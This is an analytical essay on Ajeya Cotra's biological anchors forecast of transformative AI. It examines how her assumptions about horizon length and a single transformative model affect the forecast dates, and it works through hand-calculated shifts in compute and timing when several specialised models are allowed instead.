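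Standard training uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's parameters, and it needs far more experience than a person does to learn a skill. Professional players take a few years to master StarCraft or Dota, while AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota program trained on 7,000 subjective years of Dota. GPT-3 read a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language.

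Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly write a learning method as efficient as a person's. They would more likely have to train a model to become a good learner, as evolution presumably did with animals over hundreds of millions of generations. It took a full generation, which lasted months or years, to show which animals had done better. If developers have to wait as long to tell which of two models learns better, H is also months or years.

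This argument is weaker than it looks, and Cotra lists several ways around it. People can reward behaviour that they know will help later, as parents do when they approve of homework. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and then string them together to make decisions that take much longer. Some skills carry over to longer tasks, since a model that has worked out the rules of arithmetic from small sums should be able to do larger ones. Some valuable work also has a short horizon. A venture capitalist, for example, assesses one company after another, and each assessment takes hours or days. And sometimes a model acts only at the start of an episode, and a simulation that needs less compute can then work out the consequences.

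She expects these methods to require a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so horizons of a few minutes are more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. A more accurate version of her calculation would raise the probability of short horizons over time, but the published version keeps it fixed.

Nobody had measured H directly when she spoke to Filan in 2021. She proposed a test using puzzle games in which a good player needs an hour to solve a level and gets no score until the end. If a model learned them with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies, she would move a lot of weight to the short-horizon anchor. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* presents measurement as harder. Experiments on the task in question take a great deal of careful tuning, and "even OpenAI made some mistakes" with them. One can instead reason about how long the feedback takes, but this is easy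 to get wrong. For example, a person learning to run a company gets plenty of useful feedback in less than a year.

### One average for many skills

A transformative job would include skills with very different horizons, but the formula has room for only one H. Cotra therefore needs an average. She illustrates it with a simulated creature that has to learn to move its body and also to keep going left for 10,000 steps, the only behaviour that earns a reward. If N data points teach it to move, with a horizon of one step, and M teach it which way to go, the average horizon is

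(N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M).

Moving is hard to learn and "keep going left" is easy, so N should be much larger than M. If N is a million and M is ten, the average is only 1.1 steps. Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's Dota program. A game takes about 20 minutes, but the program played well with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast combat tactics made up for a mediocre overall strategy.

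Cotra describes three views of what the average, H, would be for a transformative job. Some researchers expect H to be short because nearly all the training would consist of predicting what comes next, which gives constant feedback. The model would learn concepts this way that carry over to everything else with little extra training.

Others expect a fixed share of the data to teach long-horizon skills, especially the skill of learning. If 1% of the data points each last a year, the average data point lasts at least 3.65 days, even if the rest take no time. If 10% do, the average is over a month. Cotra leaned toward this view when she began.

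On the remaining view, each tenfold increase in horizon needs less data than the one before, because short skills partly carry over to longer ones. Cotra models this by giving a fraction q of the data to the shortest skills, a fraction q of what is left to the next shortest, and so on. The table below gives the averages for ten horizons from one second to a billion seconds, with whatever remains assigned to the longest. The middle row applies her method to a value of q she doesn't report.

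| q | Share of data at the longest horizon | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 500 | 25 days |
| 0.2 | About 1 in 7 | 4.4 years |

Even in the top row, the tiny share of data with a 32-year horizon accounts for more than half the average. A forecaster would have to know the amount of this data very precisely to estimate H accurately. Cotra was very uncertain which view was right, and thought that differing intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement about dates among the people she had talked to.

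### What the one-model requirement fixes

F and P are both near the brain's scale because one model has to do nearly everything a remote worker does. Since P is proportional to F, a model a tenth as large uses ten times less computation per subjective second and also needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times less data. Training it therefore takes about 63 times less computation. Cotra likewise says that a change of one order of magnitude in the computation needed to run the model changes the computation needed to train it by about two.

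So ten models, each a tenth the size of the transformative model, would together take only about 16% as much computation to train. This assumes that they could divide the job neatly, had the same H as the large model, and each needed only a tenth of its size. Cotra doesn't establish any of these assumptions. But by requiring one model, she puts all the necessary size into the term of the formula where it adds the most computation.

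Averaging H has a related effect. In a single model, every data point runs through the whole network, so a year-long exercise takes a year of computation at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, however simple the skill it teaches. A smaller model trained only on that skill would need less computation for the same exercise. A separate model for quick, repetitive work would have its own short H, with no averaging needed.

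Treating the transformative model as a single model gives one training cost, which Cotra compares with the largest budget a single project could raise. If there were several models, different companies could pay for them in different years.

### The anchors that skip the formula

Cotra estimates the lifetime and evolution anchors directly from biological computation, without assuming a model size or a horizon. This makes them less tied to the one-model requirement, but both still describe the computation needed to produce a single general learner.

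Cotra thinks there are two main ways the lifetime anchor's total could be right. A model could be far smaller than the brain, at 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, and learn from data points of 1 to 10 seconds. Or a brain-sized model could learn from vastly less data than existing trends predict. The small-model case could also fit a set of models that are transformative only in combination, but Cotra uses the total as the computation needed to train one model.

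The evolution anchor is even less specific about size. Cotra suggests the model could be 100 times larger than in her central estimate, could be smaller and train on much more data, or could grow during training as animals' brains did during evolution. The total includes computation by jellyfish and worms as well as by people, but she counts all of it toward a single model, treating it as the computation it took to produce a human mind.

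The genome anchor does use the formula, keeping F at 10¹⁶ and giving H a range of 1 to 32 years, but setting P at 7.5 × 10⁸. A transformative model with so few parameters would use millions of FLOP per parameter in every pass, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. Cotra is skeptical that researchers could design such a network within a few years, since it would be a large step from general-purpose machine learning toward ordinary programming.

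She finds another reading more plausible, in which the network is of ordinary size and the genome indicates how much of its training has to be long-horizon. On her central values, training 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ data points. If these last about five years each and the other 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points take almost no time, the average horizon is roughly an hour and a half. Under this reading, the genome anchor is an answer to the question about sub-skills, and it still describes one brain-sized network that learns all of them.

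### How loose "one model" is

Cotra mentions GShard, a mixture-of-experts model that contains many sub-networks and uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each forward pass, so P no longer determines F. If a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters used only one in a hundred of them at a time, F would fall to about 10¹⁴ and, on the formula, the training computation would fall a hundredfold. If developers instead kept F at 10¹⁶ and used a hundred times as many parameters, the data requirement would rise about 40-fold. Either network would still count as one model. Cotra bases her estimate on ordinary networks, however, and the formula's data requirement may not hold for mixture-of-experts models in either case.

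Cotra's own sketches of the training also involve more than one network. To train by human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict how much people will approve of an action, then use it to train the main model. She expects the method to work especially well if the reward model can be much smaller than the main model. For long horizons, she describes a population of copies that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years at a time.

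In a footnote, she says that any training run whose computation falls squarely within an anchor's range would count as that anchor working out, even if the run looked nothing like these sketches. A cluster of experts, or a main model with a small reward model, therefore meets the requirement if developers train it as one project, but not if different companies train its two halves separately.

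## What the report said about systems of several models

Cotra chose a single model because she could estimate its cost, but she never claimed that transformative AI had to come that way. She discusses alternatives in the section "What if TAI is developed through a different path?", which Karnofsky quotes at length in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She calls training one transformative model the "big model path" and describes it as one of many. Her main example of another path is an economic transition that draws on a broad range of technologies. She says the same reasoning covers a single program built by methods too different from today's to count as a descendant of machine learning.

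She told Filan that developers might train several specialised models, add some hand-written code, and transform the economy with the combination before anyone could train one model able to do it alone. Her definition of transformative AI allows for this, but her calculation does not estimate the cost of such a combination.

It is less clear how likely Cotra thought this was. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that she thinks something like the Industrial Revolution "might be more likely than the single-run scenario". But in the passages Karnofsky quotes, she lists the single model among many paths without ranking them.

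The forecast was the biggest input to Karnofsky's thinking about when transformative AI will arrive, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. But in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says that the forecast "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI in one particular way, and that they almost certainly won't. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and bring in money and attention. Companies would then work different narrow systems into different parts of the economy, and people's use of them would produce data for further training. The systems would gradually become less narrow, through better designs as well as larger training runs. At some point, "some combination of AIs" would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative, without any single "master run".

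Epoch AI makes the same concession in a footnote. Its author says the impact need not come from one model, but calls the assumption that it does "arguably still a good proxy" for the date when several systems would have that impact. Whether it is a good proxy depends on how far apart the one-model date and the several-system date are, which the author doesn't discuss there.

### What short-horizon models could do

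Part 3 has the most concrete material on specialised models. There, Cotra discusses models that get feedback on their work within seconds or minutes. She thinks such models, trained with techniques very similar to those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. In a footnote, she guesses that this holds whether one measures work by hours, wages or value added.

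Her fullest example is a model that answers customer service calls. Cotra describes four steps:

1. Train a language model on a large body of text from the internet, so that it writes sensible English in many contexts.
2. Train it further on transcripts of recorded calls, to predict what the company's representatives said.
3. Give it live transcripts of new calls and convert its replies to speech, perhaps with a person ready to step in.
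4. Collect ratings of the calls from customers or supervisors, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to score well on the predictions.

The horizon would be at most the length of a call, usually a few minutes. Cotra's best guess is much shorter, because a large part of the training would go into producing sensible English, where the horizon is close to one word, and because the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

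Her second example is writing code, which models had already begun to do. TabNine, a 2019 tool that completes a programmer's code, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters. TabNine's developers had trained it further on about two million files from GitHub. Microsoft had a similar service, IntelliCode Compose, which used a smaller model trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. Cotra thought these tools were "a little bit useful" for routine programming. Developers could improve them by rewarding the models for code that runs without errors, passes tests or earns good ratings from human reviewers.

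She also lists scheduling and booking, copy-editing, finding citations, and factory jobs such as tying knots and gluing, which are hard to program into a robot because every instance differs slightly. These tasks are all short and fairly repetitive, and developers can define either training data or a practice environment for them. She claims only that somebody could design the training problem and that a large enough model would then do the work with a normal amount of data for its size. She adds that some of these models might not be practical or worth the money to train in 2020.

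Automating 5% of all work would fall far short of increasing growth tenfold. If a set of models took over that share and supplied it without limit, output would rise by only about 5% at an elasticity of substitution of one half. At an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in the supply of that work would raise output by about 41%, a one-time gain. Cotra notes that technology has already automated most of the work people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, and that people moved into new kinds of work. That is a good precedent for many separate technologies having an enormous combined effect, but it took centuries, and her definition depends on speed.

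Later in Part 3 she adds that many professions, including law, medicine and consulting, involve quickly understanding a new problem and giving advice on it, and that a model could do this part of the work without replacing the whole person. If some long-horizon skills remained too expensive to train, people might make up for the models' weaknesses, and the resulting economic value "might count as" transformative. She expects long horizons mainly because one transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which several models working with people wouldn't necessarily have to do. A system of several models might therefore need much less feedback over months and years than one transformative model.

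The examples don't remove the need for large training runs. The customer service model starts out as a general language model, and TabNine started out as GPT-2. Developers could make hundreds of specialised products from one general model, and training that model might still be very expensive even though it would not be transformative alone. Cotra doesn't estimate the cost of this arrangement, which falls between one transformative model and a collection of unrelated ones.

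### Why the single-model date could be an upper bound

Cotra does not need to estimate the cost of the other routes. Once someone can develop transformative AI by the route whose cost she has estimated, she writes, it is plausible that somebody does so by "that route or any cheaper route".

Let M be the date when someone first trains a transformative model, and S the date when a system of several models first has the same impact. The arrival date is then

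T = min(M, S),

with further terms for any other route. T can't be later than M, whatever S is. If the specialised models come together first, transformative AI arrives before M. If they never do, it arrives at M. A forecaster who knows M but has no idea about S still has a latest date for T.

The chance that transformative AI has arrived by a given year is likewise at least as large as the chance that somebody has trained a transformative model by then. Cotra concludes that her probabilities "should be underestimates" if two conditions hold. First, the big model path must be possible at all, which she bases on the theoretical feasibility of local search, or finding the model through many small improvements. Second, she must have correctly estimated, for every year, the probability that this path would be attainable.

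She also gives a reason not to correct her figures much. For each anchor, she assumes that there is a fairly broad range of unknown ways to solve the problem at about that level of difficulty, and that the training method she describes is only an illustration. Her estimate therefore already includes, in some sense, a system of several models that needed about as much computation as the medium-horizon anchor, and moving the dates earlier to allow for it would count it twice. A route could bring the date forward only if it needed much less computation than the anchors imply, or spread the computation across projects so that no single one had to pay for all of it.

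### The gap between affording a model and having one

Cotra's calculation, however, gives C, the date when some project could first afford the computation, rather than M. A project can't train the model before it can pay for the computation, so M is no earlier than C. The upper-bound argument establishes only that T is also no later than M, so T could come before or after C.

Suppose a project could afford the training run in 2045, but nobody has suitable training data until 2060, and a system of several models transforms the economy in 2052. Transformative AI then arrives eight years earlier than it would have with a single model, but seven years later than the calculated date of 2045.

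Cotra writes that a fully precise estimate would lower the probabilities, because datasets and training environments may not be ready when the computation is. In "Translating into views on TAI timelines", she says that the model doesn't directly estimate the probability of transformative AI, and lists robustness testing and regulatory compliance as further possible delays. She expects these delays to matter most in the short term, because a few years isn't much time to build the necessary infrastructure.

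Commenters on Karnofsky's reply disagreed about how serious the data problem is. One thought GPT-3 was a lucky case, since the internet is full of text and predicting the next word is an obvious thing to train on. This commenter said nobody knew what data would teach the remaining skills, so an estimate based on computation could miss the main obstacle. Another answered that data can usually be bought. A company spending $10 billion on computation for one training run could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and collect data. The first commenter replied that the datasets people can think of, such as parallel translations, are the ones that were easy to make.

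The staffing plan could plausibly let a company overcome the problem, but if the company waits to hire its 2,000 people until it can afford the training run, it will be five years late. To avoid the delay, it has to start five years earlier and already know which data it will need.

The same commenter suggested that anyone who worries more about data could increase the 10% that Cotra assigns to "none of these". That would be a crude fix, because she treats the 10% as the probability of no transformative AI this century, and a shortage of data might last only a few years.

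Other routes help with some of these delays more than others. Data for short, repetitive work often exists already, such as call transcripts or code with tests. If only data for long-horizon skills is missing, a system of several models might avoid the shortage and arrive before the single model. But a regulator who blocked one transformative model could also block a set of models with the same effect. A delay that applies to every route pushes back both M and S, so having a second route doesn't help.

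### From upper bound to central estimate

Cotra expects the calculation to overestimate the probability of transformative AI for near years such as 2025, because datasets, testing and regulation would have had little time to catch up with computation. She expects it to underestimate the probability for distant years such as 2075, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path" by then. She treats the forecast as a whole as a "rough central estimate", neither particularly conservative nor particularly aggressive.

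Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten says Cotra treats the single run first as an upper bound, later as a lower bound, and finally as a compromise between the two. The term "lower bound" is stronger than her argument. She gives reasons why the real date could be later than calculated, but none that would prevent a cheaper route from arriving first.

Cotra admits that the judgement is informal. She was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a more principled and transparent analysis would handle separately. Her model gives a 50% chance that a transformative model will be affordable by 2052. For example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that data or regulation would still be holding back an affordable model. The 50% then falls to 40%. To get back to 50%, other routes must have a one-in-six chance of succeeding by 2052 in the remaining 60% of cases.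 That may be reasonable, but Cotra gives neither figure, so readers can't tell how closely the two effects cancel or whether they cancel near 2050 in particular.

One of the considerations in the cloud is a general burden of proof on anyone who predicts something so dramatic. Karnofsky explains that Cotra thinks her median is structurally likely to be too late, for the reasons in the upper-bound argument, but adjusts toward later dates partly because of this burden. Karnofsky makes a larger adjustment of the same kind. The burden of proof is a rule about how confident to be, not a source of delay, so it would apply even if every dataset were ready and every regulator had agreed.

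A commenter objected that the burden of proof might reverse when deciding what to do, because someone who prepares too early loses less than someone who prepares too late. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acts as though there are only about 10 to 15 years left, although his median was about 40 years away.

Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers remained fairly confident that Cotra's probabilities were too low. They gave more weight to the anchors that require less compute, and they found the argument for an upper bound more convincing than she did. Karnofsky knew several people who had read the same report and reached medians of 15 years or less. Calling the result a central estimate therefore reflects Cotra's own judgement about considerations that the calculation leaves out, and that judgement can move the median by decades.

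### How large the outside error is

Filan asked Cotra to compare the uncertainty within the model with the error from everything it leaves out. She thought the error from these omissions was considerable, but smaller than the model's own spread of about 22 orders of magnitude.

Testing this requires converting years into computation. Epoch AI lists the trends in the report's forecast: better algorithms halve the computation needed for a result every two to three years, the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and spending on the largest runs doubles every two years after 2025. Together these shrink the gap between the computation a project needs and what it can buy by about four orders of magnitude a decade. Once spending reaches its cap of 1% of the largest economy's output, the pace drops to about two and a half orders of magnitude a decade.

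A ten-year delay over data is then equivalent to an error of about two and a half to four orders of magnitude in the training requirement. A delay equivalent to 22 orders of magnitude would have to last more than half a century, so Cotra is right by this measure.

Comparing the outside error with the full width of the distribution makes the error look small, though, because much of that width consists of very low or very high compute requirements that hardly affect the middle. The 10% date (2031) and the 50% date (2052) are only 21 years apart, and an outside error of 15 years would cover most of that gap. An outside error that always pushes the same way also moves the median, whereas uncertainty that extends in both directions does not. The direction of the outside error therefore matters more for the median date than its size relative to 22 orders of magnitude.

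Later evidence is mixed on whether considerations outside the model make transformative AI come earlier or later. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, forecasters in a tournament on existential risk gave their own values for some of the inputs. Their all-things-considered dates for transformative AI were later than the dates Cotra's model produced from those inputs. So these forecasters thought the outside considerations, on balance, made transformative AI later, though they could have been wrong.

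The retrospective on Astral Codex Ten points the other way. Its author thought a forecast centred on the 2050s was no longer plausible, and that most discussion had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Moving the median from 2052 to 2035, for example, would be a shift of 17 years, while the model's 10% and 50% dates are 21 years apart. That doesn't show that Cotra underestimated the outside error, because wrong inputs, such as the pace of algorithmic progress or the growth in budgets, could also have made the calculated date too late.

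### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky thinks that people who look for a most likely year misunderstand what the method is good for. He contrasts it with a climate model, which combines best guesses for each major factor that might affect temperature into one prediction. Cotra's method leaves out factors that we can already identify and that will almost certainly matter. Karnofsky uses the method to judge which probabilities someone could reasonably defend, which he calls "bounding" as opposed to "pinpointing".

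| By the end of | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | About 20% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Over 50%, as its median is 2052 |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% | About 78% |

His reasons combine the calculation with the time developers would have for other work. By 2060, he says, they could afford some of the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to improve algorithms, collect data and clear other obstacles. By 2100, they would have had 80 years and could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. He finds some scenarios for 2036 concrete and plausible, and thinks a boom in AI investment could speed things up, but 15 years might not be enough to assemble the right data and environments.

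This deals with the gap between C and M more directly than Cotra's rough cancellation does, because it explicitly allows decades for the missing ingredients. However, he gives about a 67% chance of transformative AI by 2100, while a strict upper bound would imply at least 78% if her forecast were correct for the single-model route. The burden of proof accounts for at least some of the difference. He would normally translate "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" into 60–65%, but on this subject he lowers it to 50%.

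If someone expects transformative AI early for reasons unrelated to biology, the bound also gives them no reason to move the date later, as Karnofsky says. He wanted the bound for the many people who instinctively think that transformative AI is nowhere close and that they can ignore it.

### When the bound fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk whose essay Karnofsky was answering, had two objections. First, he thought developers would reach human-level AI by a route that nobody could yet describe. The design might not have the properties that Cotra estimates, and might contain a large component that isn't a neural network. Second, he thought her route probably wouldn't work. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size she calculates and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected from GPT-4, which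 OpenAI hadn't yet released.

The first objection doesn't undermine an upper bound if the unknown route is quicker. Cotra's combination of specialised models and hand-written code includes a part that isn't a neural network, and her argument allows for the combination to arrive first. The second objection is much more serious, because if no affordable amount of computation would make the single model work, M might never come, and the date when a project could pay for the computation would not be an upper bound.

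In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says that something "not too far off" from the design would be a strong contender, though he doesn't defend the exact design. He thinks that having enough computation for the brute-force approach, plus decades more to develop new methods and environments, gives a kind of soft upper bound. Yudkowsky had called the premise tentative and probably false, and Karnofsky calls a slightly modified version of it "tentative and probably true".

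Because Karnofsky relies on decades of further invention as well as on computation, his bound is later than the date when somebody can first afford the training run, by an amount he doesn't specify. The bound also depends on those inventions being of the right kind. The retrospective on Astral Codex Ten gives him some support. It concluded that Cotra had been right about scaling and that most of her assumptions had held up better than her critics'. That counts against an early plateau, but a bound on transformative AI requires improvement to continue until a single model, or something cheaper, can transform the economy.

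## How far the dates move if the one-model requirement is relaxed

Nobody appears to have published a run of Cotra's model that changes only the one-model requirement. Her spreadsheet has no input for the number of models. Readers can change the weights on the anchors, the price of computation, the growth of budgets, the pace of algorithmic progress and, in the notebook, the size of the model. The result is always the year when one project can pay for one training run.

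Later forecasting models don't help much in estimating this shift, because their builders mostly kept the same target. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's forecasting model and Epoch AI's GATE both adopted Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, but it still estimates the computation for one transformative model. Its default median is 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. It also uses newer data than Cotra had, so the gap between 2036 and her 2052 can't be used to estimate the effect of relaxing the one-model requirement.

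The dates and shifts for the cases below are rough estimates made by hand, not output from Cotra's model. They use her published rates to convert any saving in computation into years.

### What a factor of ten is worth

Cotra starts the affordability calculation in 2025 and assumes the largest project has a budget of $1 billion. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and if prices halve every two and a half years, it buys 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. The $1 billion budget then buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

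After 2025, three things grow. Spending doubles every two years, a dollar buys twice as much every two and a half, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a result every two to three. Each doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so with algorithms in the middle of their range, the yearly gain is

0.3 × (1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5) ≈ 0.39 orders of magnitude.

A factor of ten therefore takes about 2.6 years. It takes 2.4 years if algorithms improve at the fast end of the range and 2.7 years at the slow end.

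Cotra limits spending to 1% of the output of the largest economy. Epoch AI says she looked at earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which at its peak cost the United States about half a percent of its output. If the economy is $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year, a $1 billion budget that doubles every two years reaches 1% of output in about 2042. The budget is then around $400 billion and can grow only as fast as the economy.

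Cotra also limits the other two trends. She expects computation to stop getting cheaper around 2075, after its price has fallen by about six orders of magnitude, and she caps algorithmic gains at a level that depends on the anchor. Once an anchor reaches its cap, further progress comes only from cheaper computation and economic growth.

| Period | Growth per year in what the largest project can do | Years for a factor of ten |
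|---|---|---|
| Before spending reaches 1% of output | 2.5-fold | 2.6 |
| After that | 1.8-fold | 3.9 |
| After algorithmic gains have also run out | 1.4-fold | 7.5 |

So the same saving in computation moves the date by more years the later it comes. The figures for later decades are also the least reliable. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra considered her price forecast the least robust in the report and trusted it less for years after 2040.

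### Dates for the anchors

Cotra's report gives a median in FLOP for each anchor, and the same rates convert these medians to dates. The table counts algorithmic gains from 2025 and leaves out the ceilings.

| Anchor | Median requirement, in FLOP | Year the largest project could pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³¹ | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2043 |
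| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2047 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | 2060 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2072 |

These dates can be checked against Cotra's full model. Alexander reports in his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the model's estimates. Cotra's own date for that anchor should therefore be close to her overall median of 2052, about five years later than the date in the table. The ceilings on algorithmic gains probably explain part of the difference. Cotra also has spending growth slow gradually as it approaches the limit, whereas the hand calculation doubles spending every two years until it reaches the limit. Counting the algorithmic gains between 2020 and 2025 would widen the difference by about two more years.

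The gaps between the dates should be more reliable than the dates themselves. The later gaps are probably too small, though, because the evolution anchor in particular needs more than five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress to reach 2072.

### The same bill, paid in parts

The mildest way to relax the requirement is to keep the total training computation the same and divide it among several models. For example, ten models that together transform the economy might take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to train in total, the same as the single model in the medium-horizon case.

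If one developer trains all ten models in the same year, the dates don't move, because the developer still has to pay for 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in total.

The developer could gain a little by training the models over several years and keeping the earlier ones. Before spending reaches its limit, each year's budget is worth 2.5 times the previous year's, once cheaper computation and better algorithms are included. If the developer adds up this year's budget and all the earlier ones, the total is

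1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + … ≈ 1.7

times this year's alone, which brings the date forward by about seven months. After the limit, growth is slower, past budgets matter more, and the gain is nearly a year and a half. To get it, the developer would have to spend its entire budget on useful parts of the system every year, without knowing yet that the whole would work.

If ten separate developers each paid for one model, each would need only a tenth of the money, and the date for the medium-horizon anchor would move from 2047 to about 2043. But Cotra's $1 billion is the budget of the largest project, and this calculation assumes ten projects of that size. If the second-largest developer instead has half the largest budget, the third a third, and so on, the ten together have 2.9 times the largest budget. Even if they divide the work in exactly those proportions, the date moves earlier by only a little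 under two years.

Ten projects spending 1% of output each would together use a tenth of the largest economy's output. If the 1% is instead a limit on all such training taken together, ten equal projects would reach it in 2035, and after that their combined spending could grow only as fast as the economy. By 2042, a single project in Cotra's forecast is spending as much as all ten, so the medium-horizon date doesn't move. Ten equal projects would still meet smaller compute requirements earlier than one project would, by about two and a half years for a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP.

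Finally, the ten models may need some of the same training. Cotra's customer service model starts as a general language model, and developers of other specialised products would need something similar. If half the computation teaches skills that all ten models need, one developer has to pay for that half before anyone can specialise. Including its own specialised part, that developer pays 55% of the original bill, which brings the date forward by eight months before spending reaches its limit and by about a year afterwards. If every developer trains the common half privately, each pays 55%, and together they spend more than five times the original bill for the same result.

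### Ten models a tenth the size

Specialised models save more compute if they can be smaller. Under Cotra's training formula, a model a tenth the size takes 1/63 of the compute to train, so training ten of them takes about a sixth of the compute needed for the original model.

If one developer pays for all ten models, the date for the medium-horizon anchor moves from 2047 to about 2043 or 2044, roughly three years earlier. If ten developers each pay for one model, and all have the largest budget, the date moves to about 2040 or 2041, roughly six years earlier. If the number of data points grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as later work suggests, each shift increases by less than a year.

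The saving depends on how many specialist models the system needs. Training 30 models, each a tenth the size of the single model, costs about half as much as training the single model, so one developer could afford the system only a year or so earlier. Training 63 costs about as much as training the single model, so the date moves earlier only if several developers share the cost. An economy has far more than 63 occupations, though one model could cover several of them.

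A tenth is also a guess. Cotra's example of a model that learns new video games uses 100,000 times less computation per subjective second than her transformative model, so she thinks some impressive skills fit into small networks. But if the models need broad knowledge of language and the world to do their narrow jobs, they may not be much smaller than one general model. The calculation doesn't show which case is more typical.

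Earlier, a cheaper training run left fewer computers to run the finished model, which could hold back growth. That isn't a problem here, because a tenth-sized model costs a tenth as much to run. Ten developers who each train a tenth-sized model in a year could afterwards run about 15 billion copies each, or 150 billion in total, compared with about 100 billion copies of the single model.

The formula leaves out another possible saving. Cotra began her estimate of algorithmic progress with a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, for reasons quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but nobody can do that for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Halving the computation needed for such a model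 might also take separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

Both reasons apply much less to specialised models. A company that wants a better customer service model can measure how well the model handles calls, and doesn't need progress in motor control. If algorithms for specialised tasks improved at the 16-month pace, the medium-horizon date would be about 2041 instead of 2047, even if the models were no smaller in total. If each model were also a tenth of the size and had its own developer, the date would be about 2037. These dates are probably too early, because faster progress would also reach Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic gains sooner.

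### Models that need only short-horizon training

Relaxing the one-model requirement affects the dates most through the effective horizon length, because several models working with people might not have to learn new jobs as efficiently as a single transformative model would have to.

The median horizon is 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor, 8.8 hours for the medium and about a year for the long. If a system of several models needed only short-horizon training, and otherwise cost as much as the single model, the date would move to 2036, from 2047 for someone who had expected medium horizons and from 2060 for someone who had expected long ones.

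The ten-year shift from the medium-horizon to the short-horizon anchor is somewhat uncertain even at these rates. The two horizons differ by a factor of 1,000, but Cotra's medians for the two anchors differ by a factor of 3,000. A factor of 1,000 would shift the date by about nine years. With Epoch AI's higher median for the short-horizon anchor, 10³² FLOP, the shift is about eight years.

Short horizons also save time, which the cost doesn't reflect. Cotra notes that a model trained on tasks lasting several subjective years would have to run thousands of steps a second, or training would take too long. Even at 1,000 times human speed, one subjective year takes about nine hours. People could supply only a tiny share of the feedback at that speed, so developers would need another source. A model that learns from calls lasting a few minutes doesn't have this problem.

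Alexander argues that most human projects take less than a year or can be broken into parts that do, and he wonders whether the average AI lab employee even stays for more than a year. If a succession of such people can do valuable work, he reasons, AI systems shouldn't need horizons of years either.

This is good evidence that useful projects can be short, but Cotra's argument was about learning. An employee who stays for a year arrives with two or three decades of learning and a brain that evolution selected for its ability to learn over a lifetime. She expects that selecting a model for the same ability takes long tasks, even if the model is then used for short ones. A developer relying on short-horizon training would have to show either that the system can do without that ability or that short tasks can produce it. The system can do without it if people fill in, but relying on people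 limits the growth that follows.

Cotra already allowed for some of this by putting 20% on the short-horizon anchor, partly because models might complement people instead of replacing them. Shifting her result by ten years would therefore count part of the effect twice, and it is safer to change the weights. If someone thinks there is a further one-in-four chance that a system of several models could avoid the longer horizons, they would move a quarter of the 45% on the medium and long anchors, about 11 points, to the short one.

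By 2052, the largest project could afford enough training compute to cover about half of the medium anchor's probability distribution, perhaps nine-tenths of the short one's and only a small part of the long one's. Moving the 11 points therefore adds about six points to the 2052 probability. Epoch AI gives the forecast as 47% by 2050 and 50% by 2052, so it rises by about one and a half points a year around the median, and six more points bring the median forward by about four years. The full ten-year shift applies only to someone who was sure of medium horizons before and is sure of short ones now.

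### Compared with changes to other inputs

Other people have rerun Cotra's model with different inputs, and their results give some idea of whether shifts of this size are large.

In his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander changed several of the spreadsheet's assumptions at once. He dropped the genome anchor, raised the weight on the lifetime anchor to 20%, and gave the remaining anchors 20% each, which doubled the weight on evolution. He lowered the spending limit from 1% of output to 0.1% and economic growth from 3% to 2%, and had prices halve every three and a half years instead of every two and a half. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, with a halving every year and a half. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much".

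On the simple conversion, his faster algorithmic progress almost exactly offsets his smaller budget and more expensive computation for the medium-horizon anchor, so the date stays at 2047. Most of the 13 years therefore probably comes from his heavier weights on the two anchors that require the most computation, and from the ceilings on algorithmic gains, which his faster progress would reach sooner.

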